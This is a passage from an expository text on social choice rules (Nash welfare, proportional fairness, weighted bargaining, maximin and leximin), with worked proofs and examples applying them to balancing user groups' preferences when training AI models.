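- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the rule selects an outcome from a large set and some of the other options disappear, it still selects that outcome.

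Nash also assumed that the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded, and that both parties can gain. One can easily check that the product rule satisfies the axioms. The steps below, which take the disagreement point as (0, 0), show that no other rule does.

1. Find the feasible point with the largest product. There is only one, because if two points tied, their midpoint would have a larger product. For the hospital it is B, at (6, 4).
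2. Rescale the utilities so that this point becomes (1, 1). Here we divide group 1's utilities by 6 and group 2's by 4. A becomes about (1.67, 0.25) and C becomes (0.75, 1.125). All products shrink by the same factor, so (1, 1) still has the largest.
3. Show that no feasible point now has a total above 2. The totals for A and C are about 1.92 and 1.88. In general, suppose that some feasible point $(q_1, q_2)$ had a total above 2. Moving a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards it from (1, 1) would give the product
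$$1 + \varepsilon\,(q_1 + q_2 - 2) + \varepsilon^2 (q_1 - 1)(q_2 - 1),$$
which is above 1 when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Convexity makes this point feasible, which contradicts step 1.
4. Draw a square that contains the whole feasible set, is symmetric between the parties, and has one side on the line where the utilities add up to 2. If every point in the square were feasible, symmetry would require equal gains, and Pareto optimality would then require (1, 1).
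5. Remove the points in the square that are not actually feasible. Since (1, 1) remains, independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps it as the solution. Undoing the rescaling gives (6, 4).

The same argument works for more parties, with a symmetric region in more dimensions in place of the square.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed axiom. Critics argue that a party's best possible outcome should affect what it can reasonably claim, even if nobody selects it. Replacing the axiom with a condition that reflects this objection leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

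In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, can barter nine objects but have no money. The product is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. A rule that maximised the sum of the gains would leave the ball with Bill, because he values it at 2 and Jack values it at 1. The gains would then be 14 and 4, with a higher total but a product of only 56. Nash treated the units of each person's utility as arbitrary, so adding the two gains has no meaning in his theory. If Bill and Jack could also pay each other, and money were a good measure of utility for both, his solution would give them equal profits.

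### The same formula as a ranking

Nash's theorem picks one outcome from each feasible set, but a developer who has trained two models, neither of them optimal, needs a way to rank them. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, derived the product formula as a rule for ranking outcomes. They assumed an origin, an alternative that is one of the worst states for everyone, and showed that ranking outcomes by the product of gains over this origin meets their criteria for a rational social ranking.

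A short argument for two parties shows why the product appears. Suppose a ranking of outcomes depends only on the parties' gains, treats the parties alike, respects Pareto improvements, and stays the same when either party's gains are rescaled. Compare the gains (6, 4) with (8, 3), which both have a product of 24. If we divide party 1's gains by 6 and party 2's by 3, they become (1, 4/3) and (4/3, 1). These are mirror images, so they must rank equally. Since rescaling doesn't change the ranking, (6, 4) and (8, 3) must rank equally too.

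The same steps work for any two vectors with equal products. Dividing the first coordinates of $(a, b)$ and $(ka, b/k)$ by $a$ and the second by $b/k$ gives $(1, k)$ and $(k, 1)$, which differ only in order. If one vector has a larger product than another, it ties with some vector that dominates the other, so it must rank higher.

Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) discuss this result alongside others on welfare functions in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, which studies how to share public resources such as motorway fast lanes. If we can compare the sizes of one person's gains but not those of different people, they explain, Nash welfare is the only welfare function that respects the Pareto principle and ranks any two outcomes by the utilities in those outcomes alone. Economists call this second condition independence of irrelevant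 alternatives, the same name they give Nash's axiom about shrinking sets, but the two conditions differ. The result also needs a benchmark outcome from which to measure gains, because no welfare function meets the conditions without one.

Elokda and colleagues object to the common description of Nash welfare as a good trade-off between fairness and efficiency. They argue that trading one person's utility against another's requires a common unit. Nash welfare compares each person's gain only with that person's other possible gains.

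### Percentages and implied weights

When a policy changes slightly, the logarithm of Nash welfare changes by the sum of the parties' proportional gains and losses:

$$\Delta \log N \;\approx\; \sum_i \frac{\Delta V_i}{V_i - d_i}.$$

A small change therefore raises Nash welfare if the percentage increases in people's gains add up to more than the percentage decreases. For larger changes, we have to multiply the ratios of new gains to old ones. Moving from A to B multiplies group 1's gain by 0.6 and group 2's by 4, so the product grows by a factor of 2.4. Moving from B to C multiplies the gains by 0.75 and 1.125, so the product falls. Giving Jack the ball lowers Bill's gain by a seventh but raises Jack's by a quarter, so the product rises.

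At the best policy, no feasible change makes this sum positive. The policy therefore also maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain, so the party that has gained less counts for more. At B the weights are 1/6 and 1/4, or 0.4 and 0.6 when scaled to add up to 1. With those weights, B scores highest at 4.8, compared with 4.6 for A and 4.5 for C. But a developer can't set these weights in advance, because they depend on the gains at the solution and may change if the feasible set changes.

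As a party's gain approaches zero, its weight grows without limit. Nash welfare therefore never leaves a party with no gain if some policy gives everyone a gain. Parties with gains above zero are less protected, especially in a large group. With 100 parties, the rule would halve one party's gain if this raised the gain of each of the other 99 by slightly more than 0.7%.

The link to weighted sums depends on a convex feasible set. In the earlier example, the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Without lotteries, Nash welfare selects (4, 4), which no weighted sum would select, because its product is 16 and the others' products are 0. With lotteries, it selects the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which is worth (5, 5).

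### Proportional fairness

The percentage test gives another definition of the same solution. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, review it for a group of $n$ parties who choose a lottery over shared options. Utilities are never negative, and the disagreement point is zero for everyone. A lottery $x$ is proportionally fair if every other lottery $y$ satisfies

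$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v_i(y)}{v_i(x)} \;\le\; 1.$$

In other words, if the parties switched to $y$, their utilities would change by an average of zero percent or less. The idea comes from Frank Kelly's 1997 work on sharing capacity in communication networks. For the hospital, switching from B to A would give an average ratio of 0.96 and switching to C would give 0.94. Both are below 1, so B passes. These averages are half the totals in step 3 of Nash's proof, which uses the same condition.

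Cookson and colleagues state that a lottery is proportionally fair exactly when it maximises Nash welfare. Each person's utility is the same under all such lotteries, and it is positive if at least one option gives that person positive utility.

The same lotteries also arise as the equilibrium of an imaginary market, called a Lindahl equilibrium. In this market, each hospital group has a budget of one half, and any behaviour costs 1 to provide. Each group offers to pay for behaviours in proportion to the utility it gets from them, scaled so that its offer for B equals its whole budget. Group 1 then offers 0.83 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.38 for C, while group 2 offers 0.13, 0.5 and 0.56. Only the offers for B add up to the cost. We can therefore think of Nash welfare as giving each party an equal budget of influence.

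Nash welfare also protects groups. A coalition can object to a lottery if, under some other lottery, each member's utility multiplied by the coalition's share of the population would be at least what that member gets now, and more for at least one member. A lottery is in the core if no coalition can object to it. In the hospital, each group is half of the population, so it can object if it gets less than half the utility of its best outcome, which is 5 for group 1 and 2.25 for group 2. A fails because it gives group 2 only 1, and C fails because it gives group 1 only 4.5. B gives them 6 and 4 and passes.

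Every proportionally fair lottery is in the core. If a coalition of size $s$ had a complaint, each member's ratio $v_i(y)/v_i(x)$ would be at least $n/s$, and at least one would be strictly larger than $n/s$. The coalition's ratios alone would add up to more than $n$, contradicting proportional fairness.

Some rules apply a function $f$ to each person's utility, multiply by the person's contribution, and maximise the total. According to *Funding Public Projects* (2020), the only such rule that gives every group with identical preferences at least its proportional share is Nash welfare, where $f$ is the logarithm. To see why, suppose three groups each care only about a different project. If their population shares are $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, each project must get exactly its group's share of the money. This split maximises the total only if $a_i f'(a_i)$ is the same for all three groups. Since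 the shares can take any values that add up to 1, $f'(x)$ must be proportional to $1/x$, which makes $f$ a logarithm.

These guarantees don't carry over to choices where every option imposes a burden, such as where to put a landfill. Cookson and colleagues explain that treating burdens as negative utilities breaks the link between Nash welfare, proportional fairness and market equilibrium. For private burdens like chores, there can be several market equilibria that differ in how heavy a burden each person bears. A developer can avoid this problem if some policy makes all parties better off than the disagreement point, but not if every available policy leaves someone worse off.

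For neural networks, the guarantee is only local, as it was for the gradient methods. *FedHV* (2026) proposes a training method based on a sum of logarithms and shows that once training stops making progress, no small change to the network would bring a large average percentage gain.

### Unequal weights

Parties may deserve unequal influence, for example because they represent different numbers of people. Weighted Nash welfare raises each gain to the power of the party's weight:

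$$N_p(\pi) = \prod_i \big(V_i(\pi) - d_i\big)^{p_i}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, study this formula for a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. The parties are the theories, and each theory's weight is the person's credence in it, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be true. Splitting a theory into two identical copies and dividing its weight between them leaves the product unchanged, since $g^{0.2} g^{0.3} = g^{0.5}$. By contrast, a rule that follows the most likely theory might give a different verdict if somebody described that theory as two slightly different ones.

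They prove a simple result for two theories with opposite preferences over two options. Suppose that the disagreement point gives each theory its worst outcome. We can then rescale the utilities so that the options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1). A lottery that picks the first option with probability $q$ has the weighted product

$$q^{p_1}(1-q)^{p_2}.$$

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $p_1/q = p_2/(1-q)$, so $q = p_1$. The lottery follows each theory with probability equal to its weight. Someone with 70% credence in one theory and 30% in the other would follow the first theory 70% of the time, whereas maximising a weighted sum on these scales would mean following it every time.

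The result changes when there is a good compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add a third option worth 0.7 to both theories, alongside (1, 0) and (0, 1). Weighted Nash welfare then selects the compromise for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7. Both theories gain 0.7 at the compromise, so the implied weights in the equivalent weighted sum are $p_1$ and $p_2$. In that sum, (1, 0) scores $p_1$, (0, 1) scores $p_2$, and the compromise scores 0.7, so the compromise wins as long as neither weight is above 0.7.

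A weighted sum with the same weights also chooses the compromise in this range, but the two rules differ outside it. At a weight of 0.9, the weighted sum chooses (1, 0), so the other theory gets nothing. Weighted Nash welfare chooses (1, 0) two thirds of the time and the compromise one third of the time, so the theories get 0.9 and about 0.23.

In the hospital example, changing the weights therefore shifts the policy more gradually than it would in a weighted sum. B is the solution when group 1's weight is between 1/3 and 9/17, or about 0.53. If group 1 makes up 60% of the patients and has a weight of 0.6, the best policy follows B 80% of the time and A 20% of the time, which gives the groups (6.8, 3.4). A weight of about 0.71 gives (8, 2.5), the point halfway between A and B, which no weighted sum could single out. The solution doesn't reach A until the weight is about 0.88.

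### When one party has much more at stake

Rescaling a party's utilities does not change which option maximises Nash welfare, so the rule can't take account of how much that party has at stake compared with others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of someone who slightly prefers the taste of meat, and has 60% credence that eating it is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. Many people would say she should avoid meat. But if these are the only two options and each theory's worst outcome is the disagreement point, weighted Nash welfare is maximised when she eats meat with a probability of 60%.

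The same thing could happen with a chatbot. Suppose one group finds an overdose warning mildly annoying and another group could die without it. If the groups have equal weight and the only options are to include the warning or leave it out, the chatbot would leave it out half the time. The developer could give the second group more weight to reflect its higher stakes, but even with a weight of 0.99, the chatbot would leave out the warning in one in a hundred conversations.

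Defenders can reply that this is unavoidable without comparing utilities between parties. Any rule that favours the party with more at stake needs a common unit, and in many disputes nobody knows how to find one. Ignoring scale also removes one incentive to exaggerate. Elokda and colleagues point out that if a system grants priority by absolute urgency, its users have a reason to overstate theirs. They admit that in one-off decisions Nash welfare ignores many differences between people and ends up allocating resources at random. In repeated decisions it can do better, because it can favour each person on the days that matter most to them.

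Ignoring scale can also prevent a view with very low credence from determining the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. There are about $10^{19}$ insects, so even a tiny credence in their sentience could make their suffering dominate an expected-value calculation, and she devotes her life to them. In the simple two-option case, Nash welfare would give only a 1% chance to the option that is best under a theory with 1% credence.

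But the protection depends on the disagreement point. Suppose the favoured theory, with 99% credence, values the two options at 1 and 0 and disagreement at −1,000. The unlikely theory values them at 0 and 1, and disagreement at 0. The two theories' gains over disagreement are then (1001, 0) from the first option and (1000, 1) from the second. Nash welfare selects the second option outright, because doing so reduces the favoured theory's gain by only 0.1%.

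The rule does respond to stakes in another sense, since a party can give way on an issue that matters little to it in return for one that matters more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has equal credence in two theories and faces two decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. One theory gives most weight to preventing extinction, and the other to not killing.

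| Jenny's choices | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the decisions together, with −10 for both theories as the disagreement point, Nash welfare selects (9, 9). If she treats them separately, it selects a coin toss for each, and her expected result is (0, 0), which is much worse under both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem, because nobody can consider all of their decisions at once. An expected-value rule avoids it as long as the two issues are separable under both theories. For a language model, the example suggests calculating each party's utility over the whole range of prompts before multiplying, because applying the rule to one prompt at a time would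 miss mutually beneficial trades.

Parties can also express differences in stakes by paying each other. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* considers two people, Alice and Bob, who must divide some tokens that are worth more to one of them. Suppose Alice can cash each of 100 tokens for \$1, and Bob can cash each for \$100. Nash welfare without payments gives each of them 50 tokens, worth \$50 to Alice and \$5,000 to Bob. If they can make a binding agreement, Bob can take all the tokens and pay Alice \$5,000. He is no worse off, and she gets a hundred times as much. This requires something the parties can transfer, which patients with different views about medical warnings usually lack.

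Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that Nash bargaining is worse than maximising expected value with suitably normalised theories. They cite Jenny's problem and the way Nash bargaining treats lotteries. The stakes objection seems strongest where people can confidently make rough comparisons, as between annoyance and death. It is weaker when the parties are moral theories, because any common unit for them is controversial.

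### A middle way between the sum and the minimum

In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2022) makes a different case for the rule. He imagines choosing a policy without knowing which person you will be. His utilitarian maximises the average of everyone's expected utilities, weighted by the probability of being each person. His egalitarian maximises the expected utility of the worst-off person. Both need to know how to scale one person's utility against another's. The utilitarian also needs the probabilities, and the egalitarian also needs to know where each person's utility is zero.

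Both utilitarianism and egalitarianism can give absurd results if the utility scales are wrong. In Garrabrant's example, a utilitarian might give almost everything to Cookie Monster, who gets enormous utility from every cookie, while an egalitarian might devote almost everything to Oscar the Grouch, whose utility hardly rises whatever anyone does for him.

Garrabrant thinks we know something about the probabilities and zero points but very little about the scales. He therefore proposes choosing scales that make the two views agree. He starts with the policy that maximises the weighted average of the logarithms of everyone's utilities, then rescales the utilities so that everyone gets exactly 1. By the argument in step 3 of Nash's proof, no feasible policy now has a weighted average utility above 1, so the utilitarian is satisfied. The egalitarian is satisfied too, because raising anyone above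 1 while keeping everyone else at 1 or more would push the average above 1.

In the hospital example, the rescaled utilities are about (1.67, 0.25) for A, (1, 1) for B and (0.75, 1.125) for C. B has both the highest sum and the highest minimum. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that the Nash solution has this property.

Garrabrant corrected a claim about uniqueness after the researcher Caspar Oesterheld asked, in the comments on the post, whether Garrabrant had shown that no other solution would work. Suppose there are three people, A's utility can be at most 1, and the utilities of B and C must satisfy $b^2 + c^2 \le 1$. If we scale A's utility down far enough, A is always the worst off, and the egalitarian view only requires that A gets the maximum. Almost any efficient division between B and C can then satisfy both views under some scaling. Garrabrant proved that the solution is unique if everyone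 must also end up with the same rescaled utility, using the fact that the average of logarithms is never above the logarithm of the average.

Other commenters questioned the two views he was trying to reconcile. Anthony DiGiovanni objected that most utilitarians want to promote welfare, not satisfy everyone's goals, and would not feel obliged to make paperclips just because 99.99% of agents wanted them. Oesterheld replied that social choice theorists usually do mean preferences, because utility functions have a firmer basis than numerical measures of welfare. A commenter called SMK noted that maximising the worst case is closer to the decision theory behind John Rawls's account of justice than to egalitarianism as philosophers usually define it. Charlie Steiner argued that humans don't have utility functions at all. He said that we assign them when we model people, and that there is no neutral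 way to choose the model.

A utilitarian who believes that real comparisons are possible also has little reason to accept scales chosen to produce agreement. She should, on her view, use the true scales even if the egalitarian then disagreed. The argument is more persuasive for someone who accepts that no true scales exist and wants a reasonable way to choose which scales to use.

When the units are already comparable, as we assumed for the hospital, the three rules pick three different behaviours. Nash welfare is then a compromise in a more ordinary sense, though it need not lie halfway between the utilitarian and egalitarian sides. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves that, under one formal definition, the compromise gives more weight to the utilitarian side. *The Nash bargaining solution* uses a different measure of closeness and finds that the solution can be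 nearer to either side, depending on the ratio of the parties' utilities at the solution.

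## Maximin and leximin: putting the worst-off first

Nash welfare gives extra weight to parties that have gained little, but large enough gains elsewhere can still outweigh a loss to the worst-off party. Maximin prevents this by selecting the policy with the highest minimum utility. For the hospital, that policy is C, which has a minimum of 4.5, and no mixture of the three behaviours has a higher one.

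Maximin compares policies only by how well the worst-off party does. Suppose three parties get (3, 5, 5) from one policy and (3, 8, 8) from another. Both minimums are 3, so maximin ranks the policies equally, although the second is better for two parties and worse for none. A maximin outcome may therefore be only weakly Pareto-optimal.

Leximin fixes this. To compare two policies, we sort each one's utilities from lowest to highest and compare the lowest numbers. If they tie, we compare the second-lowest, and so on. Here (3, 8, 8) wins on the second-lowest utility. A leximin outcome is always Pareto-optimal, because helping one party without hurting another raises at least one number in the sorted list and lowers none.

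Strictly speaking, leximin is not a welfare function, because no formula can turn every list of real-valued utilities into one number that reproduces the leximin ranking. But when all utilities are whole numbers, the formula $-\sum_i q^{-u_i}$ does reproduce the ranking if $q$ is larger than the number of parties.

Leximin is also discontinuous. It ranks (3, 8, 8) above (3, 3, 3), but adding even a tiny amount to each number in the second list reverses the ranking.

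### Finding the leximin outcome

A developer choosing among a few trained models can sort each model's utilities and compare the sorted lists directly. When the feasible set is convex and contains infinitely many outcomes, a step-by-step procedure finds the best one.

1. Find the highest level $t$ that all parties can reach at once.
2. For each party, keep everyone else at $t$ or above and find out how far this party can rise. If it can't rise above $t$, fix it there.
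3. Keep the fixed parties at their levels and find the highest level that all the others can reach at once.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every party has a fixed level.

For example, suppose party 1 can get at most 3, party 2 can get at most 5, and parties 2 and 3 can get at most 13 between them. Leximin first raises all three parties to 3, which is party 1's limit. It then raises parties 2 and 3 to 5, which is party 2's limit, and finally raises party 3 to 8, giving (3, 5, 8). Maximin alone would also accept (3, 3, 3).

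Convexity guarantees that each round fixes at least one party. If every remaining party could rise above $t$ in some outcome that left the others at $t$ or more, the average of those outcomes would put all of them above $t$, so $t$ would not be the highest common level. With $M$ parties, the procedure therefore ends after at most $M$ rounds. Without convexity, the procedure can get stuck. If the only options are (3, 1) and (1, 3), the highest common level is 1, but each party can reach 3 in one of the options, so step 2 fixes neither.

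### Hammond's equity condition

Economists worked out the main axiomatic case for leximin in the 1970s. It starts from a judgment about conflicts between two parties. Suppose that two policies differ only for parties $i$ and $j$, and that $i$ is worse off than $j$ under both. Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond, requires us to side with $i$:

$$\text{if } v_i < u_i < u_j < v_j \text{ and } u_k = v_k \text{ for all other } k, \text{ then } u \text{ is at least as good as } v.$$

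The sizes of the gain and the loss don't matter. Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only criterion that satisfies this condition, anonymity and the strong Pareto principle, as Bosmans and Ooghe (2013) recount in *A characterization of maximin*. Anonymity means that swapping utilities between parties does not change an outcome's rank.

The hospital example shows the argument for two parties. Suppose we start from A, at (10, 1), then raise group 2 to 4 and lower group 1 to 4.4. Group 2 is still worse off than group 1, so by Hammond equity (4.4, 4) is at least as good as A. C gives both groups 4.5, which is better for each of them than (4.4, 4), so C must rank above A.

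With more parties, we can apply the condition repeatedly. Starting from (3, 8, 8):

- Raise party 1 to 3.003 and lower party 2 to 3.009. The result, (3.003, 3.009, 8), is at least as good.
- Raise party 1 to 3.006 and lower party 3 to 3.009. The result, (3.006, 3.009, 3.009), is at least as good again.
- Raise everyone to 3.01, which is better by the Pareto principle.

Leximin therefore ranks (3.01, 3.01, 3.01) above (3, 8, 8). Anyone who sides with the worse-off party in every two-party conflict must accept this ranking too, if "better than" is transitive. More generally, Hammond (1979) proved in *Equity in Two Person Situations* that if a society compares welfare levels and always settles two-person conflicts as leximin does, then under mild conditions it must settle all conflicts that way.

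### Deriving leximin from what we can compare

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, reached leximin without assuming Hammond equity. They asked instead which comparisons between people a planner can make, and proved that only leximin satisfies six axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | Why a critic might refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The ranking of two outcomes depends only on the utilities in those outcomes. | What a party could have had elsewhere may affect its fair claim. |
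| Strong Pareto | An outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher. | Some egalitarians object to gains that only widen a gap. |
| Anonymity | Only the utilities count, not who has them. | One party may stand for nine times as many people as another. |
| Separability | Parties who are indifferent between all the options do not affect the ranking, whatever their level. | How much a gap matters may depend on how everyone else is doing. |
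| Coordinality | Applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities does not change the ranking. | We often know roughly how much each party gains or loses. |
| Minimal equity | The rule is not leximax, which gives priority to the best-off. | Few critics would. |

Coordinality, the most important of these conditions, lets the planner know who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. For instance, taking the square root of every utility in the hospital example preserves these comparisons and leaves C with the highest minimum, but it changes the behaviour with the highest sum from A to B. A planner who accepts coordinality therefore can't rank by the sum.

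The same axiom explains why the result is so extreme. Take any two-party conflict with $v_i < u_i < u_j < v_j$. Some increasing function turns these four numbers into any other four in the same order, such as 3, 3.01, 3.02 and 8. Since the function can't change the ranking, the planner has to settle all such conflicts the same way. Always being indifferent would violate the Pareto principle, so either the worse-off party always wins or the better-off party always does. Minimal equity rules out the second. Leximin gives the worst-off absolute priority partly because it assumes that nobody can measure the size of gains and losses.

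d'Aspremont and Gevers derive utilitarianism in a parallel way. They keep independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, but let the planner compare parties' gains and losses instead of their utility levels. Adding a different constant to each party's utilities must then leave the ranking unchanged, and the sum is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Leximin fails the last one, since adding 5 to all of group 2's utilities would switch its choice among the hospital's three behaviours from C to A.

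This is a practical problem for AI developers, because a reward model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero. If they train a separate reward model for each group, they cannot tell which group is worse off until they choose a common reference point, for example by measuring each group's gains over the disagreement point.

d'Aspremont and Gevers did not regard coordinality as an obvious choice. They thought that once a planner compares people at all, the natural assumption is that both levels and gains are comparable. That assumption leaves both leximin and the sum available, and we need a moral argument to choose between them. Sen, in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, gave another derivation of leximin that is closely related to theirs and Hammond's.

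Even an egalitarian can reject Hammond equity. Bosmans and Ooghe compare (11, 11, 1000, 1000) with (10, 100, 1000, 1000). Leximin ranks the first above the second because its lowest number is higher. But moving from the second to the first takes 89 points from one poor party to give another a single point, and takes nothing from the two rich parties. By the Gini coefficient and several other standard measures, the first distribution is more unequal.

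They therefore propose a weaker condition for cases with one worst-off party and equal utilities for everyone else. It supports changes that raise the worst-off party and lower all the others, as long as that party stays worst off and the others stay equal. Such changes always reduce inequality. Maximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity. The choice between maximin and leximin is therefore partly a choice between continuity, which leximin lacks, and strong Pareto, which maximin lacks.

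Another argument for maximin starts from the more moderate and common view that tiny gains to any number of well-off people can't justify a large loss to somebody at the bottom. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) proves that anyone who holds this view must accept maximin if they also accept replication invariance, which means that copying the whole population does not change the ranking.

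Small losses for the well-off can add up to large ones. Suppose we would always accept a loss of 0.01 points for every well-off person to give one badly-off person 1 point. Take a society with one badly-off person and make 500 copies of it. If we help the 500 badly-off people one at a time, each gains 1 point, but every well-off person loses 5. By replication invariance, we must accept the same trade in the original society, where one person gains 1 point and everyone else loses 5. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, look for theories that give the worst-off some priority without making it absolute.

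### Maximin as a game against an adversary

Maximin is the developer's best play in the earlier game against an imaginary opponent who judges each policy by its worst-served party. We can also let the opponent assign the parties nonnegative weights $w_m$ that sum to 1. The game is zero-sum because the developer tries to maximize the weighted sum of utilities and the opponent tries to minimize it. If the opponent moves second, it puts all the weight on the worst-served party, so the result is the minimum utility.

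If the feasible set $U$ is convex, closed and bounded, John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order of moves does not affect the value:

$$\max_{u \in U} \min_{w} \; w \cdot u \;=\; \min_{w} \max_{u \in U} \; w \cdot u.$$

On the right-hand side, the opponent moves first and chooses the weights $w^*$ that reduce the developer's best weighted sum to its minimum, $v$. The maximin outcome gives every party at least $v$, so its weighted sum is also at least $v$. No feasible outcome has a weighted sum above $v$ with the weights $w^*$, so the maximin outcome maximises the weighted sum with these weights.

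In the hospital example, the best weighted sum is 4.5 when group 1's weight is between 0 and 1/4, and more than 4.5 when it is larger. All the weights in that range are therefore worst-case weights, and C is a best choice for each of them.

This fails on a non-convex set. In the earlier example with (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), maximin without lotteries selects (4, 4), which no weighted sum can select. With lotteries, maximin selects a fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and both sides of the equation equal 5.

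A developer can find the worst-case weights by alternating between two updates. First, train the policy to do well on the current weighted sum. Then raise the relative weight of the parties that did badly:

$$w_m \leftarrow \frac{w_m \, e^{-\eta V_m(\pi)}}{\sum_k w_k \, e^{-\eta V_k(\pi)}}.$$

Suppose the hospital starts with equal weights and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1. The best policy is A. Group 1 does much better than group 2 under A, so group 1's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.29, and B becomes the best policy. Group 1's weight then falls to just under 0.25, and C becomes the best policy. Both groups now get 4.5, so the weights stop changing.

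The process does not always settle on one policy. With (10, 0) and (0, 10), the policy jumps back and forth because each update gives more weight to the party that just got nothing. But the average over many rounds is (5, 5), so the developer should use a random mixture of the policies from all rounds instead of the last policy.

For this mixture there is a standard guarantee. Suppose utilities vary over a range of size $R$ and the developer finds the best policy for the current weights in each of $T$ rounds. With a suitable step size, the worst-served party then gets at least

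$$v - R\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{2T}}.$$

With two groups, a range of 10 and 1,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most about 0.19. The guarantee does not hold for neural networks, which rarely reach the best policy for any set of weights. Some methods for language models, including MaxMin-RLHF, still use the same idea.

If a developer doesn't know how many users in the game belong to each group, they also have a reason to use maximin that is unrelated to equality. Whatever the groups' shares, average utility across users is at least the utility of the worst-off group, and the maximin policy makes this minimum as high as possible.

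### When one party decides everything

Because only the lowest utility counts at first, a party that nothing satisfies can control the result. Suppose the hospital has a third group of patients who dislike all chatbots. They get 0.3 from A and 0.2 from each of B and C. Maximin and leximin now both select A, which lowers group 2's utility from 4.5 to 1 to give group 3 a gain of 0.1 that they may barely notice. Nash welfare would rank B first because it still has the largest product.

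If group 3 gets 0.2 from all three behaviours, maximin ranks the behaviours equally. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the other groups, and selects C. It therefore works well when a party is impossible to please, but not when pleasing that party is only almost impossible.

Being larger does not protect a group from this, because under anonymity a group of ten patients counts the same as a group of ten thousand. Similarly, a moral theory with 1% credence would have as much power as one with 99%, and more if its scores for every option were lower.

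Errors in learned rewards make the problem worse. Suppose 20 groups all get a true reward of 5 from a policy, and the estimate for each group has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 3.1 on average, while the average of all 20 will typically be off by only about 0.2. Training on the lowest estimate would concentrate on a group that only looks badly off because of estimation error. Small groups with few annotators tend to have the noisiest estimates, so they are especially likely to be wrongly ranked as worst off, or to be missed when they really are worst off.

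### Harsanyi's criticism and Rawls's principle

Maximin owes much of its fame to the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own social position, talents or interests. He argued that they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that maximin is an irrational way to make decisions. In his example, a New Yorker can keep a dull, badly paid job at home or take an excellent one in Chicago, but only if she flies there. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash. Under maximin, she should stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the job. She should also never cross a street, because a car might hit her.

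Harsanyi argued that following maximin amounts to acting as if the worst possibility were almost certain. He thought people behind the veil should instead assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected utility, which leads them to maximise average utility. Rawls objected to using probabilities that have no evidence behind them. Harsanyi answered that we can't avoid them. For example, if someone is offered a free \$100 bet on or against a candidate, her choice shows whether she thinks the candidate's chances are above or below one half.

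He also gave moral counterexamples. In one, society has spare resources that it can't divide between two people. It can either teach advanced mathematics to a person with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or give a person with a severe learning disability training that would help only slightly. Maximin favours the training, even if the mathematics student would benefit far more. It would still favour the training if it were so expensive that many people had to go without higher education.

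Another of Harsanyi's examples is less convincing as an argument against leximin. A doctor has enough antibiotic to treat one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few more months even with the drug. Harsanyi claimed that Rawls's principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But whoever goes untreated dies now, so if we measure utility by the time each patient has left, the minimum is zero either way. Leximin then gives the drug to the otherwise healthy patient, who would live longer with it. Harsanyi's conclusion depends on identifying the worst-off patient before treatment instead of comparing outcomes.

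Rawls defended giving priority to the worst-off by appealing to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not merely as means. Harsanyi argued that denying someone a resource that others need more does not use that person as a means. If it did, he said, ignoring an urgent need in order to satisfy a trivial one would violate Kant's principle even more clearly.

A stronger reply is that the job example concerns one person who takes a risk for her own benefit, whereas in a society some people get the gains and others bear the losses. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* quotes Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism extends "the principle of rational choice for one man" to society as a whole. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not about a technical point in decision theory. Rawls's version of the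 veil represents autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal concern for total utility. On this view, maximin could be a bad rule for gamblers and still be a fair rule for a society. This reply doesn't answer the mathematics example, though, because nobody in that example is gambling.

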